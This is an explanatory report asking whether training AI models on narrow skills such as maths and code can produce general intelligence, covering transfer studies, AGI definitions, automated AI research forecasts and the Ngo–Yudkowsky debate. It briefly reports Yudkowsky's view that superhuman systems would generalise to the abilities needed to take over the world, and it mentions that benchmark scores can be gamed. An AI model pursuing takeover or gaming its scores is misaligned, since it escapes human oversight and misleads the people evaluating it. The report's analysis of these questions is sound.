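# Can training on narrow skills produce general intelligence?

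## What the question means: skills, transfer and generality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with abilities as broad as a person's. AI companies train their systems on many specific tasks, especially in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training can produce general intelligence or only a collection of separate skills.

The question of whether narrow training could produce general intelligence hardly arose with the AI of thirty years ago. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It examined 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. Murray Campbell, who helped build it, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the machine learning of the day was too primitive to help much. The team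 instead wrote chess knowledge into special chips, and brought in grandmasters to choose opening moves and to play against the machine to expose its weaknesses. Deep Blue could only play chess. Engineers later reused its design in financial modelling, but the machine itself transferred no skills. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traced the popularity of the term AGI to researchers who felt that projects of this kind had neglected the goal of broadly capable machines.

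Unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess, today's language models can do many kinds of work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page on its current model, lists multi-day engineering work, directing hundreds of subordinate AI agents, difficult physics computations and data analysis. Anthropic tested an earlier version, Fable 5.1, on legal work, health questions and protein design as well as software. The puzzle is that developers still improve these broad models by giving them practice on particular tasks.

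### How developers train a current model

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large and varied body of text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report by the chipmaker NVIDIA on its model of that name, describes this stage in detail. NVIDIA pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens. Just under half of the first 15 trillion came from web pages, and the rest included program code, mathematics, academic papers, legal texts and material in eleven languages besides English. After pretraining, the model already scored 89% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 82% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

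Even here, reading and practice are hard to separate. NVIDIA had mixed in questions that it generated from the training portions of public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. When the company tried this material on a related model, the model's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, rose from 31% to 42%, while its average score in mathematics hardly changed.

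Next the model learns from worked examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards what scored well. This happens in training environments, each a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building start-ups for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, and collected examples. One environment is a copy of a software project with a bug. The model can edit files and run commands, and the grader runs the project's tests. Another environment imitates Excel. The task is to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference answer.

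The model makes several attempts at each task (16, in NVIDIA's case), and the algorithm reinforces whatever produced the better ones. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing because there are no better attempts to reinforce. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time. So this kind of training requires the model to have some ability already, most of which comes from pretraining. After practising on easier tasks, though, a model can begin to succeed at some that it always failed before.

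Mathematics and code came first because their results are easy to score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei equated the ability to check solutions with the ability to build a training environment. Wei argued that a task suits training when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the scorer can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it helps people would take years.

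Checkable tasks, meaning those with a quick and reliable score, now extend beyond mathematics and code. Barber and Denain found fast growth in environments for office work, such as filing an expense report, where another language model can grade the result against a list of criteria. One founder told them that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. This is the impression of one person who sells environments, but it shows that the question in this report's title matters financially to the companies involved.

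NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train its model on mathematics, code, search, office work, chat and much else in a single run. As the number of environments grew, each field made up only a small share of every training batch, which limited how much the model could learn about it. The company therefore also trained more than ten specialists, including ones for software engineering, office tasks and web search, each starting as a copy of a general model. The main model then wrote its own answers in each field, and the relevant specialist scored them token by token. The main model thus got some of its ability from the specialists.

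### Narrow training and transfer

The word "narrow" can describe a system or its training. Deep Blue was a narrow system, while NVIDIA's software specialist was a broad system that received narrow training. The second case is the relevant one now, because it is the kind of training developers do and pay for. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments.

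It also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a model with a lot of coding practice is good at contract law, the coding may have had nothing to do with it, because pretraining covered both. To find out, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the practice. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. The team gave a smaller NVIDIA model an extra stage of training after pretraining, on 500 billion tokens of mostly software material, then gave the versions with and without that stage identical further training. The version with the extra stage solved 64.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and the other solved 60.7%. On a companion benchmark that covers more programming languages, the scores were 62.8% and 55.8%. A fifth of the extra material repeated the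 original pretraining text, and the team monitored the model's general knowledge and common sense scores in case the practice damaged its broader abilities.

A skill is the ability to do one kind of task well, such as repairing faulty Python code, whether the model learned it from reading or from repeated practice. General capability is the ability to do well across a broad range of tasks, including ones left out of training. For example, a good office assistant can draft a letter, check a budget and work out an unfamiliar filing system. Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another.

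Psychologists have studied transfer in people for a century. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) call transfer near when the two fields are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far when they are only loosely related, as when it helps with Chinese. The gains that Singhal and colleagues measured are near transfer, from software material to software problems. It would be far transfer if the same practice made the model better at, for example, settling a dispute between neighbours.

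The word "caused" is important in that definition. Chess masters appear to be more intelligent than the general population, as *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) acknowledges, but perhaps bright children are simply more likely to take up chess. When Sala and Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons for children, the better experiments found smaller benefits. In their later and larger analysis, with 332 samples and 21,968 people, they found that memory exercises, video games, music and chess did produce near transfer. Far transfer was zero once they had corrected for unpublished failures and compared trainees only with people who had been given a different activity.

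How much this says about machines is uncertain. The human programmes were fairly short, and the people in them had ordinary general intelligence before they began. The distance between two tasks is also hard to measure. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002)

*When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn? A Taxonomy for Far Transfer* reviews a century of research, sorts transfer along nine dimensions, and rejects any single estimate of its size. Transfer is also hard to judge in a language model because pretraining may already have included something close to the supposedly distant task.

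### What counts as general intelligence

Nobody has settled what general intelligence is, and the goal has narrowed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first covered any task a human could do, including physical ones. When robotics lagged behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to only those worth money.

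OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, separate skills could be enough, even if they were unrelated, as long as they covered most paid work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human testing, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score. It deliberately leaves out the specialised knowledge of particular jobs. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories (both models have since been superseded). Mathematics counts for at most a tenth of the score, so extra mathematical skill can't make up for a missing ability. Understanding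 what other people think is one of five parts of the reasoning score, and the list doesn't include office politics.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and so rejects the educated adult as a yardstick. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this measure, the number of skills a system already has matters little.

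Suppose a company built environments for most paid work and trained a model on all of them until it beat the people who do that work. The company could truthfully announce AGI under OpenAI's charter. The same model might fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues because it lacked working memory, and we still wouldn't know how fast it could learn a job that didn't exist when the company trained it. General capability is a more modest notion than any of these, and easier to work with, because it comes in degrees and has no threshold to reach.

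### Four questions and four views

Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. The part that evidence can address comes down to four questions.

Covering tasks in training raises a model's scores on those tasks. When NVIDIA added legal material to the pretraining of a small model, its average score on more than a hundred legal tasks rose from 64.6% to 74.7%. It is harder to establish whether the gaps between covered tasks become small enough for the model's skills to work together as a general capability.

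How many tasks developers must train a model on depends on whether training transfers from one skill to another. If practice on proofs and programs also improves a model's judgement in medicine or management, developers need to cover far fewer tasks, and it matters less that they cannot score some of them. Otherwise, they have to build a training environment for nearly every task.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor but dispute its cause. Even if abilities share a common source, training in one need not transfer to the others. Gobet and Sala's evidence suggests that when people practise one ability, distant ones do not improve. Similarly, larger models could be better at everything without any single kind of practice being responsible.

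Are some abilities self-contained, meaning that their level depends little on a person's or system's other abilities? The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, pointed out that abilities can even work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. A self-contained ability would need its own training, which would be hard to provide if the ability were also hard to score.

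Views on this question fall roughly into four camps. Some people think general intelligence is just a large enough collection of separate skills, so training on enough of them will produce it. Others expect training on hard tasks to build a shared ability, such as reasoning, that improves performance on all tasks. A third group follows Chollet in equating generality with the ability to learn, which they think no collection of skills can replace. A fourth group considers social and political skill, the ability to read people and get things done among competing interests, separate from other skills. They think a system could excel at every task whose results can be checked and still be bad at persuading people.

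## The view that enough separate skills add up

People usually need a particular task done, such as checking a contract, designing a bridge or finding out why the boiler has stopped, rather than general intelligence as such. The forum post *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* proposes a "subtraction test" along these lines. The test is whether anything of value would be missing if we had every ability that AGI promises, spread over separate narrow models, but without generality itself. If nothing would be missing, then AGI is just a short name for a long list of abilities, and a company could build it by working through the list.

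### Many specialists in place of one generalist

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the task-based approach and compared it to electricity. Electricity is powerful and general, but engineers have to design a way of applying it to each task, such as a lamp for light and a motor for movement. Learning algorithms could similarly be useful for almost anything, but only after someone has gathered data and trained a system for each task. Ngo expected more from systems that handle new tasks by generalising from experience of other tasks, though he saw the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. He still thought the task-based approach would achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful. He expected it to be the first to produce superhuman self-driving cars, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

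The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large enough collection of AI services could do whatever people hoped a single general agent would do. Each service performs one bounded kind of task. Drexler's main example is translation, where the job ends once the service has turned one text into another. A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge, since a very good translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology. Some services would coordinate others by splitting up a request and passing the parts to specialists. Another would develop new services by working out what the client wants, suggesting a design, then building and testing it. General intelligence would belong to the whole collection, much as a city can supply both surgery and plumbing although hardly anyone who lives there can do both.

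Drexler also separated learning from competence. A lawyer learns and practises with the same brain, but engineers can train a system in one place and run finished copies of it elsewhere, and the copies need not learn anything. An AI developer can therefore spread the cost of training a narrow skill over any number of copies, whereas a law firm has to train every new lawyer.

Drexler wrote when most AI systems were still separate products, each built for its own task. Developers now start from one broad pretrained model, which already has some ability at most office work. But the way they improve it looks a lot like working through a list. Barber and Denain found that developers build environments for one kind of work after another, and NVIDIA trained separate specialists before teaching their skills to its main model. The defence of this method is that it may be enough, even if it is laborious,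 because the list of paid tasks is long but finite, a company pays for each item roughly once, and models that write good code can help build the next environment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes instead that a system that needs so much drilling must lack something people have.

### How much coverage a job needs

Suppose training covers 95% of the tasks in the economy and each job consists of 20 tasks. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that training covers all 20 tasks in a job is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nearly two thirds of jobs would include at least one task the system had never practised. At 99% coverage, 82% of jobs would be fully covered. Developers would need to cover about 99.5% of tasks to fully cover 90% of jobs.

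However, the gaps probably cluster in certain jobs, those with many tasks that are hard to score, and this helps the coverage view. If all the missing tasks belonged to the same 5% of jobs, the other 95% would have no gaps. A system that can do all but one of a job's tasks is also still useful to an employer, because a person can do the remaining task. And a system that covers 95% of tasks might well meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is most economically valuable work, even if it couldn't replace most workers outright.

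Real tasks usually call for several skills at once, but the arithmetic counts each task as a single item that training either covers or misses. Advising a family firm on a sale, for example, might take tax law, accounting and tact. A hundred skills can be combined three at a time in 161,700 ways, and five at a time in about 75 million. No company could build an environment for each combination, so the coverage view only works if models can combine skills they learned separately.

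*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, offers one explanation of why separate skills might add up. It treats every piece of text as drawing on a handful of underlying skills, so that a model lacking one of them will tend to mispredict the text. Prediction errors are known to fall at a regular rate as models grow. Arora and Goyal showed that if text mixes skills more or less at random, the falling errors must bring competence at pairs and larger groups of skills as well as at single ones. By their estimate, a model about ten times larger handles twice as many skills at once, equally well. It doesn't need to have seen each combination in its training text, and there are far too many combinations for that to be possible. The argument depends on the random mixing, which may not hold in real text, since text about tax law, for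 example, may rarely draw on tact.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues tested the idea in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed about a hundred language skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of logical argument. They then picked several at random, along with an everyday topic like gardening, and asked models to write a few sentences on the topic that showed all of those skills. Other language models graded the answers. Many models of the time failed when asked to combine two or three skills. GPT-4, then the strongest, had reasonable success with five. There are so many combinations of five skills that most could not have appeared in its training text.

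Practice at combining skills seems to help models beyond what they gain from learning each skill separately. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained two small models on short texts that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, including skills left out of this training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning. A model that already knew individual artificial rules for rearranging strings of letters learned to apply one after another, and then managed longer chains than it had practised. The ability carried over to a different kind of puzzle as long as the model knew that puzzle's basic steps. Training on worked answers instead did not have these effects.

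Results in mathematics have been less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues trained models on separate types of problem, then tested them on problems that needed two types of reasoning together. The models improved much more on harder versions of the problems they had practised than on the combinations, where they improved only a little. All these experiments used models much weaker than today's, and combining a metaphor and a syllogism in one sentence is much easier than selling a family firm. The experiments suggest that models do combine skills, but not reliably enough for developers to count on it.

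A model that gets better at skill combinations it never practised is showing transfer, which also makes it harder to call the skills separate. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* compares a system that has 1,000 skills and no transfer between them with a system that has 100 skills, each of which extends to slightly unfamiliar problems. Each of the 100 skills would have to lead to only nine new ones for the second system to match the first. If the new skills led to others in turn, the second system would soon have more. The coverage view is most plausible if the system also has a modest amount of this generality, enough to combine skills and fill small gaps between them.

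### The chief executive

Ngo's own objection to the task-based approach was that some jobs offer too little data to train on. His example was a chief executive, who sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing these things well depends on the industry, the firm's size and culture, its competitors, its relations with governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Ngo thought it virtually impossible to simulate so much of the world. There are also very few real chief executives to learn from by the standards of reinforcement learning, which often took billions of steps to master much simpler tasks. He accepted that an enormous effort might eventually succeed, but expected systems that generalise to succeed much sooner.

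Part of this argument is out of date. The systems that needed billions of steps began with no knowledge, while current models start with what they learned about companies, markets and law in pretraining, and can learn from a handful of attempts at each task. Developers can also train systems separately on much of an executive's weekly work, such as going through a budget or drafting a speech. On scarcity, Drexler replies that a human executive learns from one or two companies, but a developer can pool the experience of every copy of a system, just as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. A system that advised ten thousand firms would encounter more hiring decisions in a month than any person does in a career.

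Pooling produces more examples, but it doesn't make the results arrive sooner. It may take five years to learn whether a merger was wise, and by then nobody can be sure whether the merger or the wider economy caused the results. Most of what makes a chief executive good or bad fails Wei's conditions for a trainable task, which include quick checks and a score that tracks quality closely. Ngo also pointed out that human executives never had such training. Evolution and childhood prepared them for quite different tasks, and they reuse what they learned. People who hold the coverage view therefore have no training method at present for the strategic part of the job, and can only hope that skills from elsewhere will carry over.

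### AI research as the one skill that produces the rest

A company might be able to build general intelligence without training most skills separately, by training a model to be very good at AI research and having it find better ways of learning everything else. In an early version of this argument, Drexler reasoned that if advances in AI let people automate human tasks step by step, and the unautomated parts of AI research are human tasks, then advances in AI will automate those parts too. AI research is also a convenient skill to train, since much of it is programming and many experiments produce numerical results.

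*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, turned this into a scenario with dates, in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and soon afterwards surpasses people at everything. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since defined the stages more exactly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The later stage is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks.

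To get from one stage to the other, AI must be able to take over AI research, the research must keep speeding up even though it also needs computing power, and the faster research must lead to systems that excel in every other field.

#### Whether AI can do the research

The best evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from inside Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR had staff from August to October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the remaining figures. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified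 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

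So the evidence supports the claim that AI greatly helps with AI research, but not that it can do the research alone. Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

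#### Whether the research keeps speeding up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping if progress has doubled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods, and growth in the two adds up. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and that total progress then doubles from two units to four. If computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If computing power had originally contributed a third of progress instead of half, methods would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

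Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the increase in speed. Cotra adjusts for easier ideas running out sooner when research goes faster, and arrives at about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up at about twelve times. The match is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain, and the result would change a great deal if labour counted for more or less than half.

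By the same reasoning, the acceleration might stall. Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI would speed up progress only temporarily, and the help would have to keep growing to hold the new pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this finding is hard to evaluate.

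Computing power is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck, and it may also explain some of the acceleration so far. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But experiments also use computing power, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in computing power for experiments a likely driver. If so, AI has contributed less than METR supposed, and further acceleration will depend more on how quickly companies can buy chips.

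Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures largely at face value. They calculated that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as before, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their own forecasting model less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening, even with the most aggressive author's settings. On 10 November they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

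They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste, meaning the judgement to pick experiments worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Several methods roughly agree, but most of them start from information about a single company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo expected AI to replace a company's software engineers, an earlier stage, in about mid-2028. They had brought that date forward by more than a year in a single quarter.

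#### Whether better research brings every other skill

The main objection to the forecast, according to Tadepalli, is that even an AI that is perfect at AI research might not produce one that is a good chief executive. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but argue that automating all other work will have to wait for data from outside the field. METR's study of how much AI speeds up AI research provides no evidence about this later step. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers it uncertain how performance on those tasks relates to wider ability in the real world. Anyone who thought before November that AI would stall outside such tasks has no reason to change their mind based on METR's findings.

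Research judgement may be slow to improve for a related reason. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum writer ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research taste into two abilities. One is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a full-sized model. AI can practise this because developers soon learn the answer by training the large model. The other is judging whether a better score means a better model for the people who use it. This is much harder to learn, because scores can be gamed and the real test is how the model performs in the world. If both abilities improve equally fast, the adapted model predicts AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the judgement about real value improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. The sixth is an assumption, so the exercise mainly shows how much the forecast depends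 on a quantity that few people have tried to measure.

Even on the slower assumption, the delay is less than two years. Despite his doubts about training models in one skill after another, Patel (2026) now accepts the argument from automated research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. A few months earlier, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

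The remaining disagreement is about how much real-world data a new skill requires. If a system needs thousands of examples of mergers and their results, faster AI research will not make those results arrive any sooner. Automated researchers could overcome this limit by finding a method that learns from far fewer examples, as people do. The narrow skill of AI research would then have led to general intelligence by producing a system that can learn new work for itself, without a training environment for each task.

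## The view that training on hard tasks builds a shared general ability

Some researchers also expect practice on hard tasks to help a model with other work directly, whereas skill at AI research would help only indirectly, by leading to better systems. They think a model that has worked through thousands of difficult proofs and programs learns to split a problem into parts and to drop a plan that isn't working, and can then do the same with a legal dispute or a hospital's budget. If they are right, developers could leave most tasks out of training.

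The argument has three premises. First, different tasks share structure. Second, training produces mechanisms that use this structure when doing so takes fewer resources than a separate solution for each task. Third, these mechanisms also work on tasks the model was never trained on.

### How the argument works and where it could fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, debated Ngo online in September 2021 about how AI would develop. He said that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks are almost the same. He thought that tasks which look much less alike also have more in common than people realise. The human brain has a region for vision but no "Car Design Cortex", so people must design cars with abilities that also serve other purposes.

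Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear. For example, people once considered chess the height of human reasoning, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without being able to reason about anything else.

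Even if tasks do share structure, training may not find it. Suppose a network has to learn to add any two numbers below 1,000. It could store the answers to a million sums, or it could learn the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. The rule takes far less memory and also works for sums that never came up in training. But if the training material contained only fifty sums, storing the fifty answers would take less memory. Ngo argued more generally in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow field, but needs something that gets "more out of less" if it has to handle many kinds of task, learn from little data or pursue a goal for months.

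However, a large network may have room to learn its tasks separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 350 gigabytes. The 20 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's pretraining run would fill roughly 80 terabytes, over two hundred times as much, so a network of GPT-3's size could not store all the text and would have to find regularities in it. But a large network could learn a separate trick for each of a few thousand spreadsheet tasks. The pressure to find common structure is therefore probably stronger in pretraining than in practice on a small set of environments.

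Shared machinery may also fail on a new task that requires something extra. Ngo imagined a system trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well but forget what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension, but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. Neither would have surprised Yudkowsky.

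However, moving to longer texts is a smaller change than moving from proofs to negotiations. Gobet and Sala found no far transfer of that kind in people, and only controlled experiments can show whether it happens in models.

### Language models as an example

Ngo calls this way of building general AI the generalisation-based approach. A system gets little or no training on most of the tasks it will do, and relies on what it learned from other tasks. In 2020, his main example from recent AI was GPT-2 and GPT-3, both trained by OpenAI to predict the next word of a text. They could attempt many tasks, such as translation or answering questions, without specific training, whereas earlier language systems did well only on the tasks they had been specifically trained for.

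Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought GPT-3 was evidence that AI doesn't need to be trained on every skill separately. Yudkowsky recalled an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need training in many specific fields, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would be more general than that, and GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had predicted.

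Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about what GPT-3 had learned. Yudkowsky thought it mostly combined very many memorised, shallow patterns, and he suspected that scaling such models up would not be enough to produce AGI. In his written follow-up to the debate, Ngo put memorising and general intelligence at two ends of a continuous spectrum. He argued that to memorise more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some of them from others, and that if the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of the world. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his theory had not predicted their success.

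GPT-3 is also weaker evidence for the effect of narrow practice than it seems. It was trained on a single task, predicting the next word, but the text included recipes, court judgments, love letters and chemistry. GPT-3 therefore shows that a model can gain broad abilities from broad material, but not that months of practice on proofs would make a model better at unrelated tasks such as writing love letters.

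### Human evolution as an example

Natural selection favoured people who could find food, make tools and deal with their neighbours. Our ancestors did not prove theorems or manage companies, so selection never favoured those skills, yet people now have them. Yudkowsky argued that mathematicians reuse the reasoning their ancestors used to chip hand axes and understand other people. He thought that knowing the details of this reuse would make it more plausible that a system trained to prove theorems could also learn to make axes and manipulate people.

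This example shows that abilities can be reused, but not that they have to be. Brains could not have evolved specifically to prove theorems, so any brain that could prove them had to use abilities that had evolved for something else. An AI company, however, can train a model on theorems directly. Humans also applied abilities that evolved for a wide range of everyday problems to mathematics, while developers who train models on mathematics hope for transfer in the opposite direction.

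Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on another difference, the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data, less than a four-hundredth of the size of GPT-3. That is too small to carry what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch. This favours people who are good at learning in general. A network keeps what it learned earlier in training, including any number of narrow habits, so its training may favour general abilities less strongly.

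They disagreed about whether humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking that chimpanzees lack. Ngo thought the two species' brains were too similar, and had diverged too recently, for that. He thought chimpanzees have general intelligence too, but evolution never selected for using it to learn skills like those modern work requires. That selection began in humans only once they had a culture that could preserve discoveries and pass them on. If that is right, the gap between the species is poor evidence for a single core ability that suddenly makes everything else easy. AI models also learn from human culture from the start, so we shouldn't expect them to make a similar leap by acquiring it later.

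Yudkowsky did not offer a rival explanation. He said that winning the debate by correctly listing what GPT-like systems lacked would not benefit the world, because it would help people build AGI. Holding back may be sensible, but it makes his belief in a common core hard to assess. Psychologists also dispute which ancestral problems mattered most, and some think human intelligence evolved mainly for social life.

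### What the 2021 debate predicted

Although Ngo was interested in generalisation, he pointed out in 2021 that AI had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein structure prediction with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this trend to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research, which would mean that a system could do a great deal of skilled work and still be far from AGI.

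Yudkowsky believed that very different tasks draw on the same deep patterns of problem-solving, including the ability to pursue goals. He thought that if likely successors to the AI of the time became sufficiently superhuman at one task, they would tend to generalise to the abilities needed to take over the world. He expected this to happen more slowly with mathematics. In response to Ngo's forecast, he wrote that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was much less comfortable with the idea of AI designing molecular machinery before then, which he considered a different class of problem.

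During the debate he had described how a limited machine might do such mathematics. It would learn a vast number of fairly shallow patterns by practising proofs against itself, and use broad memory and deep search to make up for its lack of deep understanding. He thought it would need a separate outer program to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games. He wasn't sure this would work, but his theory didn't rule it out. Ngo instead had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understood little else.

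Both of them allowed for superhuman mathematics before AGI, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not by itself refute either. The kind of system that found the proof matters more.

### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files also passed his own checks. Alpöge had guided Claude towards combining two ideas that worked in a simpler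 setting, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

The proof was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that within a few months AI, or people with a lot of help from it, had solved dozens of open problems. In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for cases that break a rule.

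The systems responsible were broad language models. Alpöge used internal versions of Claude, which Anthropic also sells for office work and programming. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that an earlier set of ten results, published by OpenAI in August, came from an internal version of what the company called "our next major model". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model".

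This is evidence against the idea that the best mathematical AI would be a specialist, as the best chess computers were. It also makes the limited machine that Yudkowsky described seem unnecessary. A single AI agent produced almost all the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The model must have directed much of its own search, which Yudkowsky had thought a separate program might have to do. If he was right that directing a search draws on general abilities, the results are more worrying than a proof from a narrow machine would have been.

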